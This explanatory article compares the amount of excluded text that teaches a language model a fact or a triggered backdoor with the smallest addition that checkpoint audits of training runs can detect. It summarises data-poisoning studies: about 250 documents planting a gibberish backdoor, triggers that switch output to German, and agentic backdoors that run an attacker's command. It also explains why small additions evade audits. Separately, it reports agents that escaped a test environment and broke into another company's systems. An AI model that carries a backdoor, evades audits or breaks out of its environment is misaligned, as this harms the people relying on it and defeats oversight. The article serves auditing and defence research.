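# How few hazardous documents a language model needs, and how few an audit of its checkpoints can detect

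## The claim to be checked and the two quantities compared

Pretraining data filtering is the removal of certain documents from the text used to train a language model. Developers filter for quality and copyright, and some also filter for safety, because a model trained without detailed texts about a dangerous pathogen should be less helpful to someone who wants to misuse the pathogen. Outsiders usually have to trust the developer's account of what was removed. Questioning the finished model does little to check that account, because a model can memorize a text without ever reproducing it in an answer (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*).

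A more thorough check examines the training run itself. Suppose a developer says it trained a model on a filtered corpus and gives an auditor the full record of the run, including copies of the model saved during training. Suppose also that some documents that should have been excluded were used anyway, because the filter missed them or someone put them back, and that they are missing from the record. How useful the audit is then depends on two amounts of text, the least that would teach the model something dangerous and the least that the auditor could detect. If the second is larger, the model could learn something dangerous without the auditor noticing.

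### What a training run leaves behind

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The text comes in documents (web pages, papers, code files), but these differ so much in length that engineers count in tokens instead. Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. At each step, the training program computes the loss on a batch of text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss.

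An exposure is one such update on text that states a given fact or shows a given behaviour. The number of exposures can differ from the number of documents, because one document used three times in training gives three exposures, and so do three documents that each state the fact once.

Developers routinely save a model's weights during training. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and the training between two consecutive checkpoints, together with its data, is a segment. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained a small model of 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates for 18,000 updates, which gives 18 segments of roughly 490 million tokens each.

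Choi and colleagues also proposed that the auditor receive a transcript containing the declared data in training order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. They reject rerunning the whole training as a routine check because a government that audited everybody this way would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Random variation in the hardware would also keep two honest runs from ending in exactly the same weights. An auditor with limited computing power therefore retrains a few segments, or applies statistical tests that need little computation to all of them. The tests in their paper took about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original run.

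### Added data, subtracted data and claims of absence

A transcript can misstate the training data in two ways. Subtracted data is text that the developer declared in the transcript but never used. A company might declare unused text to overstate how much training a model received. Added data is text that the developer used but did not declare, such as excluded documents that ended up back in training.

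When data has been subtracted, the auditor has the disputed documents and can look for the trace that training on them should have left. Added data can't be checked this way because the auditor doesn't have the documents. The memorization test therefore doesn't apply, since it compares the loss on particular documents with the loss on comparable unseen ones. Shen and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in terms of precision and recall. Precision is whether the developer used the data it disclosed, and recall is whether it disclosed all the data it used. They consider recall very difficult to verify without knowing which texts to test for.

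A filtering claim asserts that something is absent, so it is mostly a claim about recall. To confirm it, an auditor must show that the declared corpus contains no hazardous documents and that the developer trained on nothing else. Searching the declared corpus is feasible, but a search for exact phrases misses paraphrases and translations. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which language models produced passages whose word sequences did not occur in the training data. The auditor can still search the corpus again, and a better search will find more.

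The "nothing else" part of the claim is harder to check, because nobody can look up a text that is not on the list, and countless texts could be missing from it. The auditor can instead check whether training on the declared data accounts for the whole change in the weights between two checkpoints. If it does, little other text could have been used. The auditor has to measure how little, and amounts below some minimum cannot be detected.

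### The sufficient amount and the detection limit

The sufficient amount is the smallest amount of excluded text that gives the model the fact, behaviour or capability in question. It varies with the harm, since a single fact and a working skill may require different amounts of text. It may also vary with the size of the model and the rest of its corpus.

The detection limit is the smallest amount of added data that an audit can detect with a stated probability and a stated rate of false alarms. An auditor might catch 95 of 100 additions of a given size while wrongly accusing one in 100 honest developers. Both figures are needed because an auditor could catch every addition by accusing every developer, including the honest ones.

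Choi and colleagues' definition of a valid protocol requires the auditor to accept an honest transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are both far below one half. Read literally, the definition covers every false dataset, including one that differs from the truth by a single document. They concede that no efficient audit can meet it, because an audit that uses much less computation than the original training will almost certainly miss a difference of a few data points. They therefore aim to detect transcripts that are wrong about a substantial fraction of the data. They list small additions of data among the attacks their method cannot detect, including additions that insert a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input.

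Write S for the sufficient amount and L for the detection limit. The audit protects against a given harm only where L lies below S. Where L is the larger, every amount from S up to L is enough to do the damage and too small for the auditor to catch at the stated rate. One audit can pass this condition for one harm and fail it for another. If an audit's limit were 50 million tokens, it would be of use against a capability that takes a billion tokens to teach and of none against a fact that takes one million. (These numbers are invented.)

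The right level for the stated probability depends on what kind of developer the auditor expects. Choi and colleagues assume a developer who lies only when the lie will very probably go unnoticed. Even a 50% chance of exposure might deter such a developer. It would do much less to prevent a filter from missing hazardous documents by accident, because the developer doesn't choose to let them through.

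### Why the unit matters

S and L can be compared only in a common unit, but they are rarely reported in one. Researchers who study what a model learns tend to count exposures or documents, while those who study audits tend to report added data as a percentage of a segment. Converting between these units is simple arithmetic, but it can reverse a conclusion.

In an invented example, 500 excluded documents averaging 1,000 tokens are each used once, for a total of 500,000 tokens. Every run has 100 equal segments, and all 500 documents fall within one of them. The auditor checks every segment with a detection limit of 0.1 percent of a segment.

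| Tokens in the corpus | The 500 documents as a share of the corpus | As a share of their segment | Detection limit, in documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.005% | 0.5% | 100 |
| 1 trillion | 0.00005% | 0.005% | 10,000 |
| 20 trillion | 0.0000025% | 0.00025% | 200,000 |

In the smallest run, the auditor easily detects the added documents. In the largest, an audit with the same percentage limit would miss the same documents, and would miss even an addition hundreds of times larger. In general, *n* documents of average length *l* make up a share *nl*/*N* of a corpus of *N* tokens. If they all lie in one of *k* equal segments, they make up *k* times that share of the segment. Saving checkpoints more often therefore raises the documents' share of the segment, which is one reason for an auditor to care how often the developer did so.

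Whether an audit remains useful on larger runs depends on how S, the sufficient amount, changes as the corpus grows. If a harm takes a fixed share of the corpus, S and L rise together, and an audit that works on a small run should work on a large one. If it takes a fixed number of documents, L rises while S stays the same, so the gap between them widens with every larger model. The evidence points to a fixed number for one kind of backdoor. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 documents were enough in models of quite different sizes.

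Words like "small" need the same conversion, because a small percentage can be a large number of documents. Choi and colleagues write that retraining a segment can reveal even small amounts of added data. One of the additions they tested was 5 percent of a segment, which in their run is about 25 million tokens, or 25,000 documents of the length in the invented case.

### How outsiders check training-data claims in 2026

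Developers publish descriptions of their training data, but these are too general to test. Every provider of a general-purpose model in the European Union must publish a summary of its training content on an official template. The summary is meant to increase transparency and help parties such as copyright holders exercise their rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. Shen and colleagues trace that wording to a compromise: earlier drafts required "a description", and legislators softened it after objections about feasibility and trade secrets. The law does not assign enforcement to a particular agency. OpenAI's posting names broad sources such as public data, data from partners and synthetic data, and Google's is similarly brief. Anthropic's is more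 detailed, but Shen and colleagues find none of the three specific enough to act on.

They also rank the possible forms of disclosure. Descriptions are the lowest level, followed by answers to queries about single documents, access to part of the data, and access to all of it. The public summaries in Europe and California belong to the lowest level. Even full access would not settle a filtering claim, because an auditor who sees the whole declared corpus still learns nothing about text outside it. To check the claim, the auditor also needs the checkpoints, which neither the public summaries nor the main voluntary commitments in the United States include.

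European regulators come closest to having the necessary powers. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must reduce systemic risks to acceptable levels, and the law firm A&O Shearman, in *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, lists training data filtering among the measures. Signatories report their measures to the EU's AI Office before they release a model, so a regulator can at least get a filtering claim in writing. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 2026, a request for access to a model may cover its source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's own employees can reach. Checkpoints and training data are not on the list. It is open-ended, so the Commission could arguably request both in a particular case, but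 the access rules do not oblige a provider to have kept its checkpoints.

Six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026) describes this and their other commitments, on internal safety teams, technical controls and board reviews, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The commitments are voluntary, set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and do not mention training data or checkpoints.

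Outside evaluators have so far received much less than a transcript. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most of them could only send a model inputs and read its outputs at the end of 2025. Developers resist deeper access because they fear losing trade secrets, and they have kept access narrow even after serious incidents. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

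Checkpoint audits exist as proposals and prototypes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that treaty inspectors retrain between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the operator of a data centre hand the entire transcript to a second data centre that both sides trust, which would ease the worry about secrets. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a working system that writes a signed record of every update during training and replays a random sample of updates as a check. They tested it on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, and in their 2-billion-weight reference run training took at most 1.19 times as long. The developer has to switch the system on at the start of the run, so it cannot check models that already exist.

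## How many exposures teach a model a fact

The sufficient amount is easiest to measure for a single fact, because researchers can invent one that appears nowhere in the ordinary training data and so know how many exposures the model has had. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, did this with OLMo, a family of models whose checkpoints and training data are public. Each exposure made the fact more probable in the model's predictions, but much of the gain then faded. A model therefore builds up knowledge of a fact only if it sees the fact again before the gain from earlier exposures is gone.

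### What one exposure does

Chang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as a fortieth government of Mars. They resumed training from checkpoints of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and inserted the passages into ordinary batches of about 4 million tokens. Forty of the passages appeared once. Another 40 appeared ten times in identical wording, and the last 40 appeared ten times in different wordings, in both cases once every 100 updates. Training then continued on ordinary text for 1,500 updates.

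Each passage came with 15 unfinished test sentences. Five repeated a sentence from the passage, five paraphrased one, and five could be completed only by combining several statements from the passage. Chang and colleagues tracked the log probability the model assigned to the correct ending. It rose sharply within 50 updates of an exposure and then fell. The rise was largest for the repeated sentences and smallest for those that required combining statements. The first exposure to a passage gave the largest gain, and later exposures gave roughly equal gains.

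The sinking followed a regular pattern. Write *R*(*t*) for the fraction of the improvement that is left *t* updates after its peak. Between two moments *t*₁ and *t*₂,

*R*(*t*₂) − *R*(*t*₁) ≈ −*a* · log₁₀(*t*₂/*t*₁),

where *a* is the decay constant. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but the formula is logarithmic: each tenfold increase in the time since the peak costs the same number of percentage points. In the 7-billion-weight model, resumed from a checkpoint at 500 billion tokens, *a* was 0.23 for passages seen in varied wording and tested with paraphrased sentences. Extending the fitted line, Chang and colleagues estimated that the improvement would reach zero after about 87 billion tokens, or 20,800 updates. Together the two numbers imply that 53 percent of the gain is left after 100 updates, 30 percent after 1,000 and 7 percent after 10,000. The experiment followed the models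 for only 1,500 updates after the exposures ended, so the last figure and the zero point are extrapolations.

Chang and colleagues use the zero point to infer a "learnability threshold", the interval between exposures beyond which a model never learns a fact, however long training lasts. They caution that the true threshold may differ from their estimate and probably varies with the kind of fact. Because they measured probabilities rather than answers, their results do not show how many exposures a model needs before it will state a fact when asked.

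### A worked example of spacing

The fitted line can show how much the spacing matters. For the case above it is

*R*(*t*) = 0.23 · log₁₀(20,800/*t*),

and zero from 20,800 updates on. Suppose that every exposure adds the same gain, counted as one unit, and that each gain fades on its own schedule. If the exposures come every *d* updates, the amount left after *n* of them, just before the next one, is *R*(*d*) + *R*(2*d*) + … + *R*(*nd*).

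| Exposures so far | One every 100 updates | One every 1,000 updates | One every 25,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 100 | 17.0 | 1.8 | 0 |

Suppose the model needs five units before it can state the fact (an invented figure). With an exposure every 100 updates, it reaches five units after 15 exposures and can state the fact for as long as the exposures continue. With one every 1,000 updates, it never reaches five, because the total levels off at 1.8 units, when the oldest gains disappear as fast as new ones are added. With one every 25,000 updates, each gain disappears before the next exposure, so the total is no higher after the hundredth exposure than after the first.

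The example is simpler than a real training run. Chang and colleagues measured how the combined improvement from ten exposures fades, and nobody has shown that the gains from each exposure fade independently. If repeated gains reinforce each other, the totals would be higher. But in any model where gains fade and eventually vanish, the same number of exposures gives different results at different spacings.

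### Model size, batch size and wording

The gain from each exposure was clearly greater in the model with 7 billion weights than in the one with 1 billion. It also lasted longer. For varied wording and paraphrased tests, the estimated zero point was about 22 billion tokens in the smaller model and 87 billion in the larger. The two models had different learning rates (the size of the adjustment made at each update), so some of that fourfold difference may not come from model size.

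A checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens into the run gained no more per exposure than one from 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that models trained on more text know more mainly because more facts recur often enough to be learned, not because the models learn faster.

When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size to a sixteenth, each exposure gave a larger gain, but the zero point fell from 87 billion tokens to about 2.5 billion. They compared only two batch sizes and reset part of the training program's state for the smaller one, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a threshold measured with small batches may be far too strict for a developer that uses large ones.

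Repeating a passage word for word raised the model's scores more at first than rewording it did on all three kinds of test, but the gain faded faster, and by the end of the experiment the two methods had left the model at a similar level. Rewording's one lasting advantage was that the model did almost as well on paraphrased sentences as on exact ones. A model that has seen only exact copies is therefore more likely to learn the wording of a passage than the fact it states.

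### Counts from controlled experiments

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) varied the number of exposures directly. In *Physics of Language Models*, they trained models only on computer-generated biographies and calculated how many bits of information the models had stored. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A birth date, chosen from 67,200 possibilities, carries about 16 bits, and a whole biography carries about 48, not counting the name.

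After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, across model sizes and several kinds of data. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per weight for models of the same general type. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together.

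These results measure how many facts fit in a model that has been given as many as it can hold, so they don't show that learning one fact takes between 100 and 1,000 exposures. A handful of excluded documents takes up almost none of that space, so storage is no obstacle to learning them, and one fact may need far fewer exposures than it takes to fill a model to capacity.

Other training text does interfere with learning facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts uninformative text, models with 100 exposures to each fact stored only a twentieth as much about the biographies as they did without the added text. The amount stored fell by a factor of three with 300 exposures and 1.3 with 1,000. The loss was greatest for rarely repeated facts, and an excluded document in a web-scale corpus is usually also repeated rarely among much other text.

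Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, used a setup closer to ordinary pretraining. They invented 2,048 facts, for example that "Arqous" is a spice made from celery stalks, and had a language model write 200 to 300 texts about each, averaging about 20 tokens, in the style of blog posts, news items and forum replies. They mixed these texts into web text, trained models with 360 million weights on about 7.2 billion tokens, and tested them with four-choice questions. Accuracy in English rose from 34 percent with no exposures to a peak of 96 percent. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 exposures, and accuracy leveled off near 1,000.

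Three hundred exposures of 20 tokens come to 6,000 tokens, less than a millionth of the training data. Models would probably need more exposures to produce the right answer unprompted, which is harder than picking it out of four. Gaber and colleagues also trained models with 7 billion weights on 140 billion tokens, showing them each fact up to 1,000 times in each language. Accuracy again rose with the number of exposures, though they do not give a curve that could be compared with the small models'.

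They varied the wording because of an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li. As they summarise it, models had to be trained on a fact in several phrasings before they could use it outside the original sentence, and five phrasings were enough. When a 360-million-weight model trained on English and Arabic was questioned in one language, an exposure in the other language was worth about 1 percent of an exposure in the same language. At 7 billion weights, it was worth about 6 percent. Translations of an excluded document therefore add little to the exposure count for the original language, at least in models of these sizes.

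### Why counts from real corpora look higher

Models seem to learn much more slowly in studies of facts that were already in the corpus. Gaber and colleagues suggest that one such study, by Kandpal and colleagues in 2023, may have overcounted exposures. It estimated them from the frequency of entities (people, places, organisations and the like), but a text can mention an entity without stating the fact being studied. If a city appears in 5,000 documents and 2 percent of them give the year it was founded, the model has had 100 exposures to the year, but counting mentions of the city would give 5,000.

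In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tested which count best predicts whether a model recalls a fact. They trained models of up to 1 billion weights on the English Wikipedia after linking each mention of an entity to an identifier, so that "Buffalo" the city and "Buffalo" the football team had separate counts. The number of passages that named both the subject of a question and its answer predicted correct recall better than the number that named either one alone, and better than the number of visits to the Wikipedia page, a common measure of how well known something is.

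Even this count can be too high, because a report that a minister has left Paris for a tour of France mentions both places but not that Paris is the capital. It can also be too low, because a search for names misses passages that use "the team" or "she" instead. These errors may not cancel out, and they probably differ between kinds of fact.

With these reservations, two further studies show how recall rises with frequency. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models of 172 to 432 million weights on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted every sentence that named both halves of a fact. The models correctly answered 79 to 89 percent of multiple-choice questions about facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, and 26 to 33 percent of questions about the rest. The less frequent group covers everything from 0 to 1,023 sentences, so these results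 don't show that a fact needs about a thousand exposures. Larger models did better on that group, but size made little difference on the frequent facts.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model after it had trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Across 12 languages, the share of facts it recalled rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their frequency. They then searched for the number of documents that best separated recalled from unrecalled facts. For English, this threshold was 108 documents, and it classified 82 percent of the facts correctly. The model recalled roughly 80 percent of the English facts, so guessing "recalled" every time would have been nearly as accurate.

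Neither study found a sharp boundary. The largest model that Gottesman and colleagues tested learned roughly 8 percent of the facts that appeared in ten passages or fewer, and it forgot roughly 5 percent of those that appeared in more than 1,000.

### Whether a fixed number is enough

A fixed number of documents seems to be enough for one kind of backdoor, whatever the model's size. But *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which learning facts depended on their share of the training text. The researchers mixed synthetic biographies with educational web text and varied the biographies' share. A model with 70 million weights, given biographies of 320,000 people, learned almost nothing about them when the biographies made up 25 percent of the text or less, and improved steadily only above 30 percent. A model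 with 410 million weights, given 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero accuracy at a share of 30 percent and reached 80 percent accuracy at 40 percent.

More training did not help below the critical share. At a share of 20 percent, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy stayed near zero, as did the larger model's after about 200 exposures. Gaber and colleagues' 360-million-weight models, however, learned most of their facts from 300 exposures, so no single threshold applies to every model and mixture.

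Gu and colleagues explain the failures by competition for space. A small model cannot store everything, and it lowers its loss most by storing what recurs most often. Storing a biography that appears too rarely lowers the loss less than storing another regularity of web text, even if the model has room for all the biographies. Learning therefore depends on how often each fact appears. Gu and colleagues tested this by removing some biographies while keeping the total share of biographies in the training data the same, so that the remaining ones appeared more often. Keeping half of them raised the 410-million-weight model's accuracy on the full set, including the removed biographies, from near zero to 37 percent, but keeping 62.5 percent left it near zero.

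The effect is relevant even to a few excluded documents. This is easier to see when the shares are converted into the number of tokens between exposures to the same biography. The 320,000 biographies came to about 32 million tokens, so at a share of 20 percent each one recurred every 160 million tokens, too rarely for the smaller model to learn them. At 30 percent, where it began to learn, the interval was about 107 million tokens. The larger model failed at an interval of 430 million tokens and succeeded at 320 million. In the run by Gaber and colleagues, 300 exposures in 7.2 billion tokens meant one every 24 million. This is much more often than either model needed, so the two sets of results are compatible.

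The threshold also depends on model size. Gu and colleagues' theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as

*f* ∝ 1/*M*^(α+1),

where *M* is the size of the model and α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. They measured α as 0.283, which gives an exponent of about 1.28. To test the prediction they trained models on 10,000 biographies of very different frequencies, which together made up 1 percent of the text. The exponent came out at 1.15. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models likewise recalled less popular facts, with Wikipedia page views standing in for frequency.

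The number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact is this threshold frequency multiplied by the length of the training run. If developers increase the corpus in proportion to the model's size, *M*, the number scales as *M* divided by *M*^1.15. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would then need about 30 percent fewer exposures. The number can therefore stay roughly constant when models and their data grow together, even though the underlying rule concerns frequency. If a developer trains the same model on more text, the number rises in proportion to the corpus.

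The OLMo results of Liu and colleagues fit the idea that recall depends on how frequently a fact appears in the training data better than the idea that a model learns a fact after a fixed number of exposures. The model recalled about 80 percent of the English facts after 209 billion tokens and hardly improved over the next 1.5 trillion, although the number of exposures to most facts must have grown about eightfold by the end. If a fixed number were enough, the model should have learned many of the rarer facts during that time. However, most of the facts in the test were well known, so there was not much left to learn.

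The measured exponent gives only a rough estimate for today's larger models. The threshold for the 410-million-weight model was one exposure about every 370 million tokens. Extrapolating from it implies a threshold of one exposure about every 10 billion tokens for a model of 7 billion weights and every 140 billion for one of 70 billion. Two other figures are available for models of the smaller size. Liu and colleagues' cut-off of 108 documents in 1.7 trillion tokens is one every 16 billion, and Chang and colleagues put the point of complete forgetting at 87 billion tokens. All three methods are uncertain, and the highest figure is about nine times the lowest.

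Over a run of 20 trillion tokens, the extrapolated intervals correspond to about 2,000 exposures for the 7-billion-weight model and 150 for the larger one. At 20 tokens per exposure, 2,000 exposures total 40,000 tokens. If each exposure took up a whole document of 1,000 tokens, the total would be 2 million, or 0.00001 percent of the corpus. The amount sufficient to teach a fact can differ by a factor of ten or more depending on whether a model needs a fixed number of exposures or a critical share of the training data, but even the larger amount is a tiny part of a large training run.

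## How many documents teach a model a triggered behaviour

The evidence does not settle whether a model needs a fixed number of exposures to learn a fact, or a certain share of the corpus. Researchers have tested the same question more directly for backdoors. They are concerned about data poisoning, in which an outsider publishes text on the web, developers collect it for training, and the model acquires a hidden behaviour. Poisoned documents missing from the transcript count as added data, like any other missing documents.

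### From percentages to counts

Early studies of pretraining measured poisoning as a percentage of the data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues planted several kinds of backdoor in models of up to 7 billion weights by poisoning 0.1 percent of the corpus. They trained all the models on the same number of tokens, so a given percentage always meant the same amount of poisoned text, and the experiment could not show whether the percentage or the amount mattered. In practice, developers train larger models on more text, and 0.1 percent of a large corpus is a lot for an outsider to plant.

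In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the corpus grew, so their percentage fell. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, corpus size and number of poisoned documents three times, producing 72 models.

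The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success by the increase in perplexity, which rises with loss, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a clear success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor failed at every size.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical run of the length used in the earlier example.

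| Model | Corpus, in tokens | 250 documents as a share | One document every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens |
| (hypothetical) | 20 trillion | 0.000002% | 80 billion tokens |

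Souly and colleagues tried only three counts, so 250 is an upper bound on the number of documents this backdoor needs. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published training curves that narrow the estimate slightly. The gibberish began to appear after roughly 100 to 150 documents in the two largest models and after roughly 150 to 250 in the smallest. The smallest model also ended up with the weakest backdoor after 250 documents.

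### Count or frequency

A constant document count across model sizes does not rule out that learning depends on the documents' frequency in the corpus. Gu and colleagues' work on facts suggests that the count can stay roughly constant even then if models and corpora grow together, as they did in Souly and colleagues' main series.

The runs on half and double the usual data are a better test because they vary the corpus size for the same model. Both the 600-million-weight and the 2-billion-weight models acquired the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents on all three corpora. If the required proportion were fixed, the largest corpus would have needed four times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. This is good evidence that the required number is fixed instead, though only over a fourfold range of corpus sizes.

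Souly and colleagues tested a wider range of dataset sizes in fine-tuning, a shorter stage after pretraining in which developers adapt a model with a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples still determined whether the backdoor worked when they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In a similar experiment, they taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German. This backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

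They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results:

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*),

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a dataset a hundred times larger (100,000 examples instead of 1,000) raises the number needed for any given success rate by only about five. The formula is better for the trend than for the level, since it puts 80 percent success at 32 to 37 examples, fewer than the real runs took. Souly and colleagues also warn that quite different formulas can fit the same data.

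Anthropic acknowledges that it is unknown how far the count holds beyond 260 billion tokens. There is some reason to expect a limit. In the hypothetical run of 20 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 80 billion tokens apart. Chang and colleagues estimated that a model with 7 billion weights takes about 87 billion tokens to lose everything it gained from seeing a fact. If backdoors fade at a similar rate, 250 documents might be too few in a run of that length, unless a larger model retains them for longer. Nobody has published an experiment that tests this.

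### Updates, batches and model size

Souly and colleagues tested what else might affect the count in experiments that took less compute, using Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-weight model from a checkpoint midway through its run and taught it to switch to German in response to the trigger. Over 300 updates, they varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on, and their share made little difference.

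They also started from checkpoints about a quarter of the way, halfway, and almost all the way through the original run. All three models learned the backdoor after about four batches containing only poisoned examples, although the last had already seen four times as much clean text as the first.

The model did need more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to go through a certain number of successive updates on the behaviour, and that examples in the same batch contribute to only one update. Ten poisoned documents in one batch would then count as a single exposure. This hardly matters for a few hundred documents that slipped past a filter and are scattered through a large corpus, because almost every one of them brings its own update.

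The number of updates can't be the only factor, however. Four updates were enough in the Pythia test, where each batch held 1,024 poisoned examples, while 100 documents scattered through a whole run were too few in the main experiment. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different behaviours, but it suggests that the strength of each update matters too. A test on GPT-3.5 Turbo also suggests this, because the number of examples needed for 80 percent success fell from 90 to 20 when Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate sixteenfold.

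Larger models train on more clean text, which could dilute the poisoned documents, but they also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues think these two effects may roughly cancel out, which would help to explain why larger models don't need more poisoned documents. Chang and colleagues' measurements of how models learn facts are consistent with this explanation.

### Fading and later training

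The gibberish backdoor was measured at the end of pretraining, but a released model has usually been through several more stages, called post-training. These stages turn a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them.

Clean training weakens backdoors. Souly and colleagues gave the Pythia models at least 1,700 more updates on clean text after they had learned the switch to German, and the backdoor's success rate slowly declined. In one case it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, which is also how models forget facts. The speed of the decline varied with how the poisoned examples had been presented in training, but Souly and colleagues did not explain why because they had only three cases. In the Llama experiments, training on about 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

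They also tried a small imitation of safety training by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. A hundred examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. This test favours safety training because the examples train the model against the behaviour that the backdoor produces, and a developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists can't choose examples that way.

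Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier results as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues had found that gibberish backdoors survived post-training, while backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. So the figure of 250 documents applies to a harmless behaviour in a model that has not had the post-training it would get before release.

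### A backdoor in an agent

Teaching a more serious behaviour took far more text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in agents, which are models that act on a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command when it met a trigger. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on poisoned corpora, then put them through three stages of post-training on clean data.

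They sampled 32 answers to each test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if the command appeared in any of them. This suits an attacker who gets many chances, but it gives much higher figures than the success rate of a single try. The table shows both measures for the 4-billion-weight model after post-training. The corpus had 100 billion tokens, and the two triggers were a rare string and a kind of text that can occur in ordinary use.

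| Poisoned documents | Trigger | Prompts with a success in 32 tries | Single tries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | ordinary text | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 2,500 | rare string | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 50,000 | rare string | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| about 500,000 (0.1% of the corpus) | rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| about 500,000 (0.1% of the corpus) | ordinary text | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The first three rows come from single runs, and the last two are averages of three runs. The 500,000-document figure is calculated from the average document length in the smaller runs, about 200 tokens. The backdoor also never fired in four more single runs on the two smaller models with 250 documents.

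The documents were much shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Here 250 documents came to 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the text that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. The fairer comparison is with 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens. At that amount, the model produced the command less than once in a thousand tries with the trigger and never on the same tasks without it, so the backdoor existed. If "sufficient" means that the model does what the attacker wants most of the time, only the largest amount was sufficient, and only with one of the two triggers.

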